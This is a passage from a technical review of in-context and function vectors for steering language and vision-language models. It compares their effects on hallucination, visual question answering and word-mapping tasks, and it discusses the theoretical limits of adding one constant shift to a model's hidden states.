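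That constant vector came from the actual effect of demonstrations, not from an awkward contrast between sentences and labels, so better pairs might not be enough to make an ICV work on this model. But function vectors are also constant, and on Mistral they raised classification accuracy by 16 points, nearly matching demonstrations.

Even this ranking changes from one study to another. Kwon and colleagues, who did not include the ICV in their comparison, found that function vectors improved average accuracy by only one to three points on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, much less than task vectors did. *Iterative Vectors* (Liu and Deng, 2025) refines a vector over repeated rounds that imitate training without changing the model's weights. In Woo and colleagues' tests, this method averaged higher than the ICV on four of the five models, but lower on Llama 3.2 3B.

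The ICV also slowed the model down. On maths questions with Llama 3.2 3B, adding the vector and restoring the length at every layer made the wait for the first word about 46% longer than without steering. Prompts with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of demonstrations caused a much longer delay, making the wait roughly five to 123 times as long. But in classification, where the first word is usually the whole answer, the ICV's one-point average gain on this model doesn't justify a wait almost 50% longer.

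## Describing images and answering questions about them

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch, and a language model, the text decoder, processes them together with the user's words. Researchers have tried ICVs on hallucination, where these models name objects that are not in the picture, and on visual question answering, where a vector would have to replace demonstrations made of pictures, questions and answers.

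### Steering the encoder and the decoder

Liu and colleagues developed visual and textual intervention (VTI) to reduce hallucination. In an initial experiment, they added slight noise to pictures and found that most of the encoder's output hardly changed, but about 15% varied a lot. Averaging the output over many noisy copies of a picture reduced hallucination, whereas noise without averaging tended to increase it. But averaging requires many runs for every new picture and loses detail, so they measure the change that averaging makes on 50 pictures and add that change when encoding all later pictures.

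For the encoder, the wanted state is the average over 50 copies of a picture, each with random patches masked, and the unwanted state comes from the intact picture:

$$\Delta^{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h(\text{masked copy } i) - h(\text{picture})$$

VTI takes the principal direction of these differences at every layer and patch position. It is unclear how much each mask hides. The main text describes masking "a few patches", but the appendix gives a mask ratio of 0.99, which, taken literally, would hide almost the whole picture.

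For the text decoder, each contrastive pair consists of an accurate caption and a hallucinated one for the same picture. GPT-3.5 listed objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, and a vision-language model included some of them in the hallucinated caption. In the published example, a man sits on his luggage in a train or bus, and the hallucinated caption adds a passenger with a water bottle. The accurate caption is about 130 words long and the hallucinated one about 80, so the difference vector reflects caption length as well as the added details.

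At inference, VTI adds the image directions at every layer of the encoder and the text directions at every layer of the decoder, with a separate strength for each set. All the tests used the same vectors, built from 50 examples.

### Fewer invented objects

The POPE benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. VTI raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% on the open model LLaVA-1.5, by 5.5 points on InstructBLIP, and by 1.7 points on Qwen-VL. On questions about randomly chosen objects, the share of LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers that were right rose from 89% to 94%, and the share of objects it found when they were present rose from 77% to 84%, so the improvement didn't come simply from answering "no" more often.

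Liu and colleagues also had the models describe 500 pictures in detail and scored the captions with CHAIR, which checks the objects in a caption against a list of those in the picture. On LLaVA-1.5, using the image and text vectors together lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 51.0% to 35.8%, and the captions still covered about as many of the real objects. The image vectors alone lowered the share to 43.2%, and the text vectors alone lowered it to 41.0%.

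On a third benchmark, MMHAL-Bench, GPT-4 judged that 51% of the steered answers contained a hallucination, compared with 62% without steering, a difference of about 11 answers out of 96.

### Shorter captions

Shorter captions have fewer chances to include mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found that VTI reduced the average length of LLaVA-1.5's captions from 98.7 to 80.3. To see why, they fed the model the same caption with and without steering and compared the score of the token that ends the text with the score of the best alternative. VTI narrowed the gap between the two scores throughout the caption, which made the model more likely to stop.

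A rough calculation indicates how much this matters. Suppose every stretch of a caption is equally likely to contain an invented object, and a share $p$ of captions contain at least one. Shortening the captions from length $L$ to $L'$ changes that share to

$$1-(1-p)^{L'/L}$$

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, $p$ was 48.8% before steering, so the formula predicts 42.0% for the shorter captions. The measured figure was 40.7%, so stopping early could account for nearly all of the improvement. In the original results, Liu and colleagues measured 35.8%, far below the 48.0% that the formula predicts. They had chosen strengths for that test that kept the captions at a similar length, and their captions shrank by only 8%. VTI can therefore do more than shorten captions, but how much more depends on the setting.

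Zhang and colleagues blame the shorter output on the random masks, which change many things in the model besides its tendency to hallucinate. The masks can't be the whole cause, because when Liu and colleagues used text and image vectors separately, the text vectors, which come from pairs of captions, shortened the output about as much as the image vectors did. The lengths of the example captions may contribute. If accurate captions are usually longer, their last hidden states come from a model that has already written a lot, and pushing other states towards them could make the model behave as if it had nearly finished. Using captions of equal length within each pair would test this.

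### Losses on other tasks

In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied VTI to a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and found a larger drop in performance. The model's score on MM-Vet, where a language model grades answers to varied questions about pictures, fell from 70.2 to 56.4.

They describe this as damage to general reasoning, but the steered model seems to have become worse mainly at recognising things and writing about them. Its scores for writing and knowledge fell by 21 and 19 points, while its maths score rose by four. On MME, another broad benchmark, its perception score fell by 13% and its cognition score by only 3%. Shorter answers could explain part of the decline.

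The loss was smaller on two older models, at 3.0 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.5 on LLaVA-NeXT. Wu and colleagues describe VTI's text vector as a mean difference instead of a principal direction, and they don't give its strength when describing the baseline. A lower strength might have done less harm on Qwen2.5-VL.

All three studies tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives each score without steering and then with VTI:

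| Study | POPE accuracy (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) | Pictures captioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 79.8 → 86.5 | 51.0 → 35.8 | 500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 81.4 → 85.8 | 48.8 → 40.7 | 1,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | 85.6 → 84.9 | 54 → 35 | 100 |

VTI reduced invented objects in every study, but its gain on POPE was not consistent. POPE accuracy with VTI was similar each time, and the main difference was the model's accuracy without it. Wu and colleagues added "Please answer yes or no" to each question, which may have fixed some of the same errors as VTI.

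On Qwen2.5-VL, VTI reduced the number of captions with an invented object from 14 to 9 out of 100 when captions were limited to 64 tokens, but with a limit of 512 the number rose from 31 to 35. Each figure has a standard error of three to five percentage points, so neither change is strong evidence alone, but the results give little reason to expect VTI to help this model with long descriptions.

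### Two proposed remedies

Wu and colleagues instead give the model an accurate caption with and without the picture, and average the differences between the hidden states. The resulting vector should isolate what the picture contributes, but it overlaps with a direction for guessing, which they find by comparing an invented caption with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here", both without a picture. They subtract the overlap, much as Li and Kasneci do for refusal. They then add the rest at one late layer, but only when the current hidden state points too far away from the vector.

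The subtraction made strong steering safer. Without it, the model repeated itself or produced empty output at high strength, and the hallucination scores fell to zero because such captions name no objects. With the full method, the newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, invented objects in 25 of 100 long captions instead of 31, and its score on MM-Vet, which tests other abilities, rose slightly to 72.2. The older LLaVA-1.5 invented objects in 30 captions instead of 54, but its MM-Vet score fell from 35.9 to 33.5, nearly as low as with VTI (32.9).

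Zhang and colleagues also add the principal direction at every layer, but they change the pairs by training a small network to alter the picture's vectors. The model then responds as it would to a blurred, masked or missing picture, while the probabilities of less likely words stay nearly unchanged. As a result, the difference between the original and altered states contains less that is unrelated to hallucination. On LLaVA-1.5, 31.0% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 40.7% for VTI. The average length was 93.5, so steering at every layer doesn't have to shorten the text much if the pairs are good enough.

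The trade-off also appears in a method that steers only while the model processes the prompt. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the image states reduced hallucination the most but lowered the F1 score, which combines accuracy with coverage. Steering the last text token as well recovered the loss.

### Questions that ask for different things

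Visual question answering seems less suited to a single vector. Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue in *LIVE* that earlier vectors worked because tasks such as antonyms follow one easily recognised pattern, whereas visual questions can require different abilities. For example, "What is this?" requires the model to recognise an object, and "How many are there?" requires it to count. A vector extracted from a mixture of such questions would then capture only the simplest patterns, such as answering "yes" or "no".

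They tested this on IDEFICS-9B, an open model that accepts demonstrations with pictures. The tests used 10,000 questions from VQAv2, a general collection, and the 5,046 validation questions of OKVQA, which require outside knowledge. For the ICV, they used 32 examples and took the question as the unwanted text and the question with its answer as the wanted one. The table gives accuracy in percent:

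| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Function vector | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| ICV | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Task vector | 43.7 | 32.7 |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| Trained vector (LIVE) | 58.5 | 50.1 |

The ICV closed a fifth of the gap between zero-shot prompting and demonstrations on VQAv2 and almost none of it on OKVQA. On OKVQA, the best strength was 0.00001, the lowest tested, and accuracy fell to 22.5% at 0.01. On VQAv2, accuracy was highest at 0.01, the highest strength tested, where it reached 34.8%, almost four points more than at 0.001. A stronger vector might have done better on VQAv2.

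On VQAv2, Peng and colleagues found that the ICV gave meaningless answers, such as a bare line break, to 522 questions about numbers and 2,072 questions in the "other" category. The unsteered model gave two and 257 such answers, respectively. About a quarter of all the ICV's answers would therefore have been useless for any question, which is not what one would expect from a model that confuses counting with naming.

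The choice of pairs may explain this. Every difference vector runs from a question without an answer to a question with one. Adding the shared part of those differences may make the model treat the new question as already answered, and a line break often follows an answer in a prompt. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one would remove this difference, since both sides would include an answer.

### A trained vector with the same form

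LIVE stands for Learnable In-Context Vector. Like an ICV, it adds one vector at each layer, the same for every question, but it learns those vectors and a strength for each layer. IDEFICS has 32 layers with 4,096 entries per hidden state, so LIVE learns 131,104 numbers, including the strengths.

Peng and colleagues trained the vectors on 8,000 questions per dataset. For each question, they ran the model with 32 random demonstrations and recorded its probabilities for possible answers. They then adjusted the vectors so that, without the demonstrations, the model gave similar probabilities but made the correct answer more likely. Varying the demonstrations helps the vectors capture what the demonstrations have in common. With the vectors, the model scored 2.4 points higher on VQAv2 and 1.6 points higher on OKVQA than with the demonstrations, and took about an eighth of the time to run.

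This success undermines part of the argument for the method. If one set of fixed vectors can handle questions about both names and numbers, the variety of the questions doesn't rule out a fixed vector. The untrained ICV must have failed for some other reason, such as its demonstration pairs, its strength or the way it summarises the differences.

The ICV changed the model's hidden state in a direction almost unrelated to the useful change that demonstrations produce. Peng and colleagues compared the change each method made to the hidden state of the first answer token with the change made by 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2, the cosine similarity was 0.74 for the trained vector, 0.49 for the task vector and 0.03 for the ICV. On OKVQA, the ICV's similarity was −0.19.

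Training also needs far more data than extraction. The trained vector scored 29.4% on VQAv2 with 100 training questions, below the ICV built from 32 examples, and reached 49.7% with 300. For someone with only a few dozen examples, LIVE wouldn't be a practical replacement.

### How much a fixed shift can do

There is a mathematical reason to expect some loss from a fixed vector. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, write the output of an attention head for a token $q$, when the prompt contains demonstrations, as

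$$a(q) + \mu(q)\,\bigl(a_D(q)-a(q)\bigr)$$

Here $a(q)$ is what the head would output from the question alone, $a_D(q)$ is what it would output from the demonstrations alone, and $\mu(q)$ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. The second term is the shift the demonstrations cause. Its size and direction depend on the token, so a constant vector can only approximate it.

Jiang and colleagues let the size vary with the token but keep one learned direction per head. On IDEFICS-9B, their method beat the next best by 4.0 points on VQAv2 and 5.0 on OKVQA. The advantage was smaller on LLaVA-Interleave 7B, where Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, compared it with LIVE. Both scored 75.2% on VQAv2, and Jiang and colleagues' method led by two points on OKVQA.

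Ding and colleagues trained only two vectors and added them once to the model's input, one to the tokens that introduce the answer and the other to most of the rest of the prompt. This raised VQAv2 accuracy from 27.7% to 76.1%, compared with 68.6% for eight demonstrations. They reported the round of training that scored best on the validation questions, which slightly inflates the trained methods' scores but can't explain a gain of 48 points.

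Two vectors totalling 8,192 numbers are unlikely to contain separate instructions for counting, naming and every other kind of question. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly set the form of the answer and bring out answers the model already has. Jiang and colleagues similarly cite evidence that demonstrations in visual question answering often convey the answer's format more than the rule for finding it. This remains contested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies in which text, format or context cues mattered more than the pictures in the demonstrations, but also one in which models learned unfamiliar tasks from the demonstrations.

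### One change of behaviour or many mappings

The two sets of results seem at first to fit the division between behavioural and mapping tasks. Avoiding invented objects in captions is a single, general change in behaviour, and vectors extracted from 50 examples made captions more accurate on several models. Answering questions about images requires many different mappings, and an ICV extracted from 32 examples barely helped.

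The results support this only for untrained vectors, and even that comparison is uneven. VTI's caption pairs contrast two complete descriptions of one picture, while the ICV's pairs contrast an answered question with an unanswered one, and the models and strengths also differed. The same VTI vectors also improved answers to different kinds of question. On MMHAL-Bench, the average grade (from 0 to 6) rose from 1.67 to 2.42 for counting and from 2.58 to 3.75 for the attributes of objects, though there were only 12 questions of each kind.

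The trained vectors make the division harder to maintain. If a model can already count and name things, the question indicates which to do, and the vector may need to make only one change, which is to have the model give a short answer in the expected form. One could test this directly by extracting one ICV from counting questions only and another from naming questions only. If mixing the questions makes the ICV fail, each of these should do much better on its own kind of question than the ICV from the mixture. If both still produce line breaks, the pairs are the more likely cause.

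## Why one shift may suit a style better than a mapping

The method adds the same vector whatever the input is. This works for a style such as politeness, because the same push suits every rude sentence. It is a difficulty for any mapping, where the correct output depends on the input. When the task is to name a country's capital, the answer is "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, and no single vector contains the right capital for every country. Even an ICV built only from counting questions would have to produce "two" for one picture and "five" for another.

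### One vector for Paris and Tokyo

This argument assumes the vector has to contain the answer. If the model has already learned the capitals, the vector only has to make it retrieve one.

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a vector of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the model's leading candidate for the next word was "Poland" until layer 19, where a perceptron added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw". They saved that vector and substituted it for the perceptron outputs in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China". The leading candidate became "Beijing". The hidden state already represented China, so the vector had to supply only the step from a country to its capital.

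Across all countries, the right capital became the most likely next word 21% of the time. A similar vector for capitalising words succeeded 54% of the time, and one for the past tense 8%. These scores are modest, but each vector came from a single example. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, where each input has one output and no two inputs share an output.

Function vectors seem to work differently. Todd and colleagues found that they have almost no effect when added in the last layers, where the vectors from GPT-2 Medium work best. Function vectors must start a computation that later layers carry out, because a vector that simply moved a word to its partner should work just as well in late layers as in early ones. Todd and colleagues also built a substitute vector that favoured almost exactly the same words as the function vector when they converted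 each directly into word probabilities. On capitals, the substitute reached 29% accuracy and the real function vector 83%, so favouring the names of capital cities isn't enough to explain the function vector's effect.

The idea of a lookup also fits a result from *Steerable but Not Decodable*. Across 12 tasks, function vectors worked best on the tasks the model could already partly do without examples. The correlation between unsteered and steered accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model.

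Constancy is a real limit at the last layer, where the model has no computation left to start. The score of a possible answer $c$ there is the product of the hidden state $h$ and a fixed vector $w_c$, so adding $v$ gives

$$w_c^\top(h+v) = w_c^\top h + w_c^\top v$$

The second term is the same for every input, so it can make "Paris" more likely for all countries, but it can't favour "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. Kwon and colleagues tested such a vector on text classification with Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the changes that demonstrations made to the last hidden state and added that average for every text. Accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.5% for the unsteered model. When they instead used a linear formula to predict the change from each text's own hidden state, accuracy was 75.2%.

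An ICV has segments at both early and late layers. The early segments could start a lookup, while the late ones mostly make the same words more likely for every input, perhaps including "Paris" if France was among the pairs. Adding only the segments from the lower half of the model would test whether the late ones do harm.

The fact that an ICV is constant can't explain why ICVs did worse than function vectors on Llama 2, since function vectors are constant too. It also can't explain why ICVs did better on most of the mapping tasks on GPT-J. An experiment could settle this by training a vector of the same shape as an ICV on capitals and antonyms, as Peng and colleagues did for questions about pictures. If the trained vector matched the function vector on words it had not seen in training, a fixed shift at every layer would be sufficient, and the problem would be how the ICV method finds its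 shift.

### What theory allows a single vector to do

Theoretical results differ on which mappings a single vector can produce. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They prove that training on question-and-answer sentences can teach it to find an answer by adding a task vector to the representation of the question word. They limit this claim to some factual questions with one-token answers. On this account, one vector can map countries to their capitals but not words to their antonyms, because the same shift would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot".

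Dong starts from a different idea, that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the original ones. In a simplified transformer, demonstrations with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ lead to a prediction for a new input $x$ that is proportional to

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

If a single blended demonstration $(x^*, y^*)$ replaces the separate ones, the prediction becomes $y^*(x^{*\top}x)$. Because $x^{*\top}x$ is a number, every prediction is a multiple of $y^*$, so the mapping has rank one.

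Such a mapping generally can't work in both directions. Suppose it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Then both are multiples of $y^*$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the mapping twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must give $x$ again, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The output is therefore either a copy of the input or its negative, and Dong identifies these two cases with copying and antonyms.

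To test this on Llama 7B, Dong mixed each task with its reverse, so that the model had to turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". The task vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task | Task vector, forwards | Task vector, backwards | Task vector, both ways | Demonstrations, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
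| English to French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
| Present to past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Singular to plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Antonyms | | | 73 | 83 |
| Copying a letter | | | 98 | 100 |

The pattern matches the prediction. However, demonstrations also did badly on some of the mixed tasks, so not all of the loss comes from compressing them into a vector.

The explanation is less convincing than the pattern. If the task vector were literally a rank-one mapping, all its outputs would be multiples of one vector, so it couldn't turn 26 small letters into 26 different capitals either. Yet it did this 91% of the time. A simpler reading is that the mixed demonstrations contain two instructions, "make it a capital" and "make it small", and the vector blends them. Consistent with this, the model usually gave the right letter but got the case wrong. Antonyms need only one instruction, "give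 the opposite", whichever word comes first.

Dong also inserted a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt with one demonstration. On Llama 13B, this raised accuracy on the two-way tasks only from 60.4% to 61.8%, so rank may not be the main obstacle.

Neither theory describes an ICV, which acts on every token at every layer. Dong's argument also requires a vector that contains an input and an output, and in question-and-answer pairs most of the input cancels in the subtraction. Even if the rank-one limit applied, it wouldn't explain why ICVs did worse on capitals, which is a one-way task, or on antonyms, which Dong's theory allows. Running ICVs on the letter task forwards, backwards and both ways would test whether the limit applies to them. If they did equally well on all three, it would not.

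### What the difference vectors have in common

The choice of pairs offers a more specific explanation. Subtracting a toxic sentence from its polite rewrite leaves mostly the change of tone, while subtracting "France" from "Paris" leaves the step from a country to its capital along with any other differences between the two words.

Some invented difference vectors illustrate how much this matters. The first entry represents what all the pairs share, and each other entry represents something specific to one pair.

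| Pair | Style | Mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 4, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 4, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 4) |

Every vector has a squared length of 17, so the three in each set total 51. For the style pairs, the principal direction is about (0.99, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08), and the squared projections onto it add up to 49, or 96% of the total. For the mapping pairs, the principal direction is about (0.40, 0.53, 0.53, 0.53), and the squared projections add up to 19, or 37%. Three orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 33%.

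The mapping vector therefore contains more of each training pair's own entry than of the shared step. If the second entry stood for Paris, using the vector on a prompt about Kenya would push the model more towards Paris than towards capitals in general.

An unusually large difference makes this much worse. If the last mapping vector is (1, 0, 0, 5) instead of (1, 0, 0, 4), the principal direction becomes about (0.24, 0.09, 0.09, 0.96), which lies almost entirely along that pair's own entry. The plain mean changes much less, to (0.37, 0.49, 0.49, 0.62) when scaled to length one.

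More pairs should help, because the shared part accumulates while the separate parts do not. With $k$ mapping pairs of the original kind, the shared entry accounts for this fraction of the principal direction's squared length:

$$\frac{k}{k+16}$$

The figure is 24% with five pairs and 86% with 100. If real differences resemble these, then having few demonstrations hurts mappings more than styles.

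There is some evidence that steering works better when the difference vectors agree. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured the angle between each difference vector and the average on 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. Where the vectors pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way. Overall, about a third of answers moved the wrong way, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A longer account of the same research, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours.

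The size of the differences seems to be a less useful guide. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average difference and the quality of steering. Both studies covered only behaviours, so they can't show that poor agreement is what separates mappings from styles.

For capitals, the shifts agree more closely than in the invented numbers. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took hidden states from Llama 2 7B and tested whether, for example, Athens minus Greece plus China came closest to Beijing among all the words in the task. The right capital came closest 47% of the time. When they first multiplied the hidden states by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to 80%, about the same as the model's own accuracy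 after five demonstrations. Keeping only 256 of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not lower accuracy. The shift from country to capital is therefore fairly consistent, but it occupies a small part of the hidden state, while an ICV uses the whole hidden state.

This explanation fits antonyms and synonyms better than capital cities. It doesn't fit capitalisation, because the vector from GPT-2 Medium shows capitalising can be a consistent step, yet the ICV from plain pairs left Llama 2's score on that task unchanged. The explanation also applies mainly to plain pairs. In the question-and-answer format, the random strings may make the differences agree well without containing much information about the particular mapping.

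To test this, one could compute the share of the summed squared length that the first direction captures for each behavioural and mapping task, then compare it with how well the ICV works. Each task should use the same number of pairs, because the share depends on that number. If agreement explains the difference, a mapping and a style with equal agreement should be about equally easy to steer, and going from five pairs to 100 should help mappings more than styles.

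### Attention heads that carry a task

Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors are more accurate on tasks where a few attention heads have a large causal effect. They measured a head's effect by inserting its saved output into a prompt with shuffled answers and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 10% to 25%, for example, the effect is 0.15. They averaged each head's effect over many prompts, then added up the averages for the 20 most influential heads on each task. The total was high for capitals and low for detoxification. They infer that broad behaviours probably don't depend on just a few heads.

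Part of this correlation follows from how researchers build function vectors. They choose the heads by this effect, so a function vector should work best where the effect is largest. The correlation is also rough because it covers only six tasks.

The low total for detoxification may reflect the measurement more than the heads, because a polite rewrite has no single right answer and the calculation counts only the opening in the answer key. Suppose a head raises the probability of each of ten polite openings from 2% to 5%. Their combined probability rises from 20% to 50%, but the calculation gives an effect of 0.03.

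Shuffling causes a second problem. It breaks the relation in a prompt about capitals, but a prompt of shuffled polite rewrites still shows the model only polite answers. A head that carries politeness may therefore give almost the same output as before, so inserting its average output changes little. Its measured effect would be close to zero even if the model depended on it entirely.

The researchers could fix both problems by replacing the polite answers in the shuffled prompts with rude ones and using a classifier to score how polite the model's replies become when each head's output is inserted. If the effects were still small, the conclusion that tone doesn't depend on a few heads would be much better supported. If a few heads had large effects, the function-vector recipe could start from those heads for tone as well.

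None of this directly explains how ICVs behave, because computing one doesn't involve ranking heads. A task that doesn't depend on a few heads may or may not have a clear direction in the whole hidden state. A function vector is a single direction in the hidden state at one layer, and it works for capitals, so a useful direction for that task exists. Brumley and colleagues suggest that ICVs do worse on mappings because a single direction in the whole hidden state is unlikely to contain the precise mechanism of such a task, but this doesn't explain why comparing pairs fails to find the direction for capitals.

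One reason may be that ICVs come from the last token of each text, after the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* extracted function vectors from different tokens of prompts with demonstrations. On Qwen3 models, almost only the vectors from the colon just before an answer made the model perform the task. In a question-and-answer pair, the two texts are identical up to and including that colon, and later tokens can't influence it, so the difference between their hidden states there would be exactly zero.

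This suggests computing an ICV from the hidden state at the colon in prompts with several demonstrations, using correct answers on one side and shuffled ones on the other. If accuracy on mappings rose to the level of function vectors, the original gap would be due to where the method reads the hidden state. If not, the next step would be to keep the same prompts but use only the outputs of the influential heads instead of the whole hidden state. An improvement then would suggest that the rest of the hidden state had been interfering.

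### One right answer or many

Scoring may explain part of the contrast between styles and mappings. Suppose a vector makes the model replace its best reply with a similar one in three cases out of ten. A cheerful review is still cheerful if "great deals" becomes "lovely service", so the sentiment score doesn't change. But if "Paris" becomes "Lyon", the answer is wrong, and accuracy on capitals falls by up to 30 percentage points.

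Accuracy can also hide partial success. The vector from GPT-2 Medium moved the right capital from about tenth place among possible next words to about third on average, but only first place counts as correct. A tone classifier would register a comparable partial change if that change made enough of the likely replies polite.

A vector may also need less precision to steer a behaviour than to apply a mapping. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from the same questions in seven prompt formats. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were nearly perpendicular, yet no format was clearly better than the others. Several directions can evidently produce the same change in behaviour. Repeating the comparison for capitals would show whether mappings need a more precise vector.

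Strict scoring can't fully explain the ICV's deficit, because function vectors were scored against the same answers and did well. It could still explain much of the deficit if ICVs disturb word choice more than function vectors do. This is plausible because ICVs change every token at every layer. On capitalisation, however, the steered text was about as varied as the unsteered text, so any disturbance there must have been mild.

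The reported scores don't show what the wrong answers were. If the ICV's errors on capitals were mostly other capital cities, it had conveyed the kind of answer but not the right one. If they were definitions or sentences about tourism, it had failed to convey the task, and accepting a wider range of answers as correct would make no difference.

Researchers could test how much the scoring matters by scoring each task with both a lenient and a strict rule. For capitals, the lenient rule would accept any capital city, and the strict rule only the right one. For detoxification, the lenient rule would accept any polite reply, and the strict rule would require the model to give the human rewrite of a toxic sentence a higher probability than polite rewrites of other sentences. If ICVs beat function vectors on both tasks under the lenient rules and lost on both under the strict ones, the apparent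 division between styles and mappings would come mainly from the scoring. If ICVs still led on detoxification and trailed on capitals when both tasks were scored with the same kind of rule, the cause would have to be in the vectors or in how the model responds to them.
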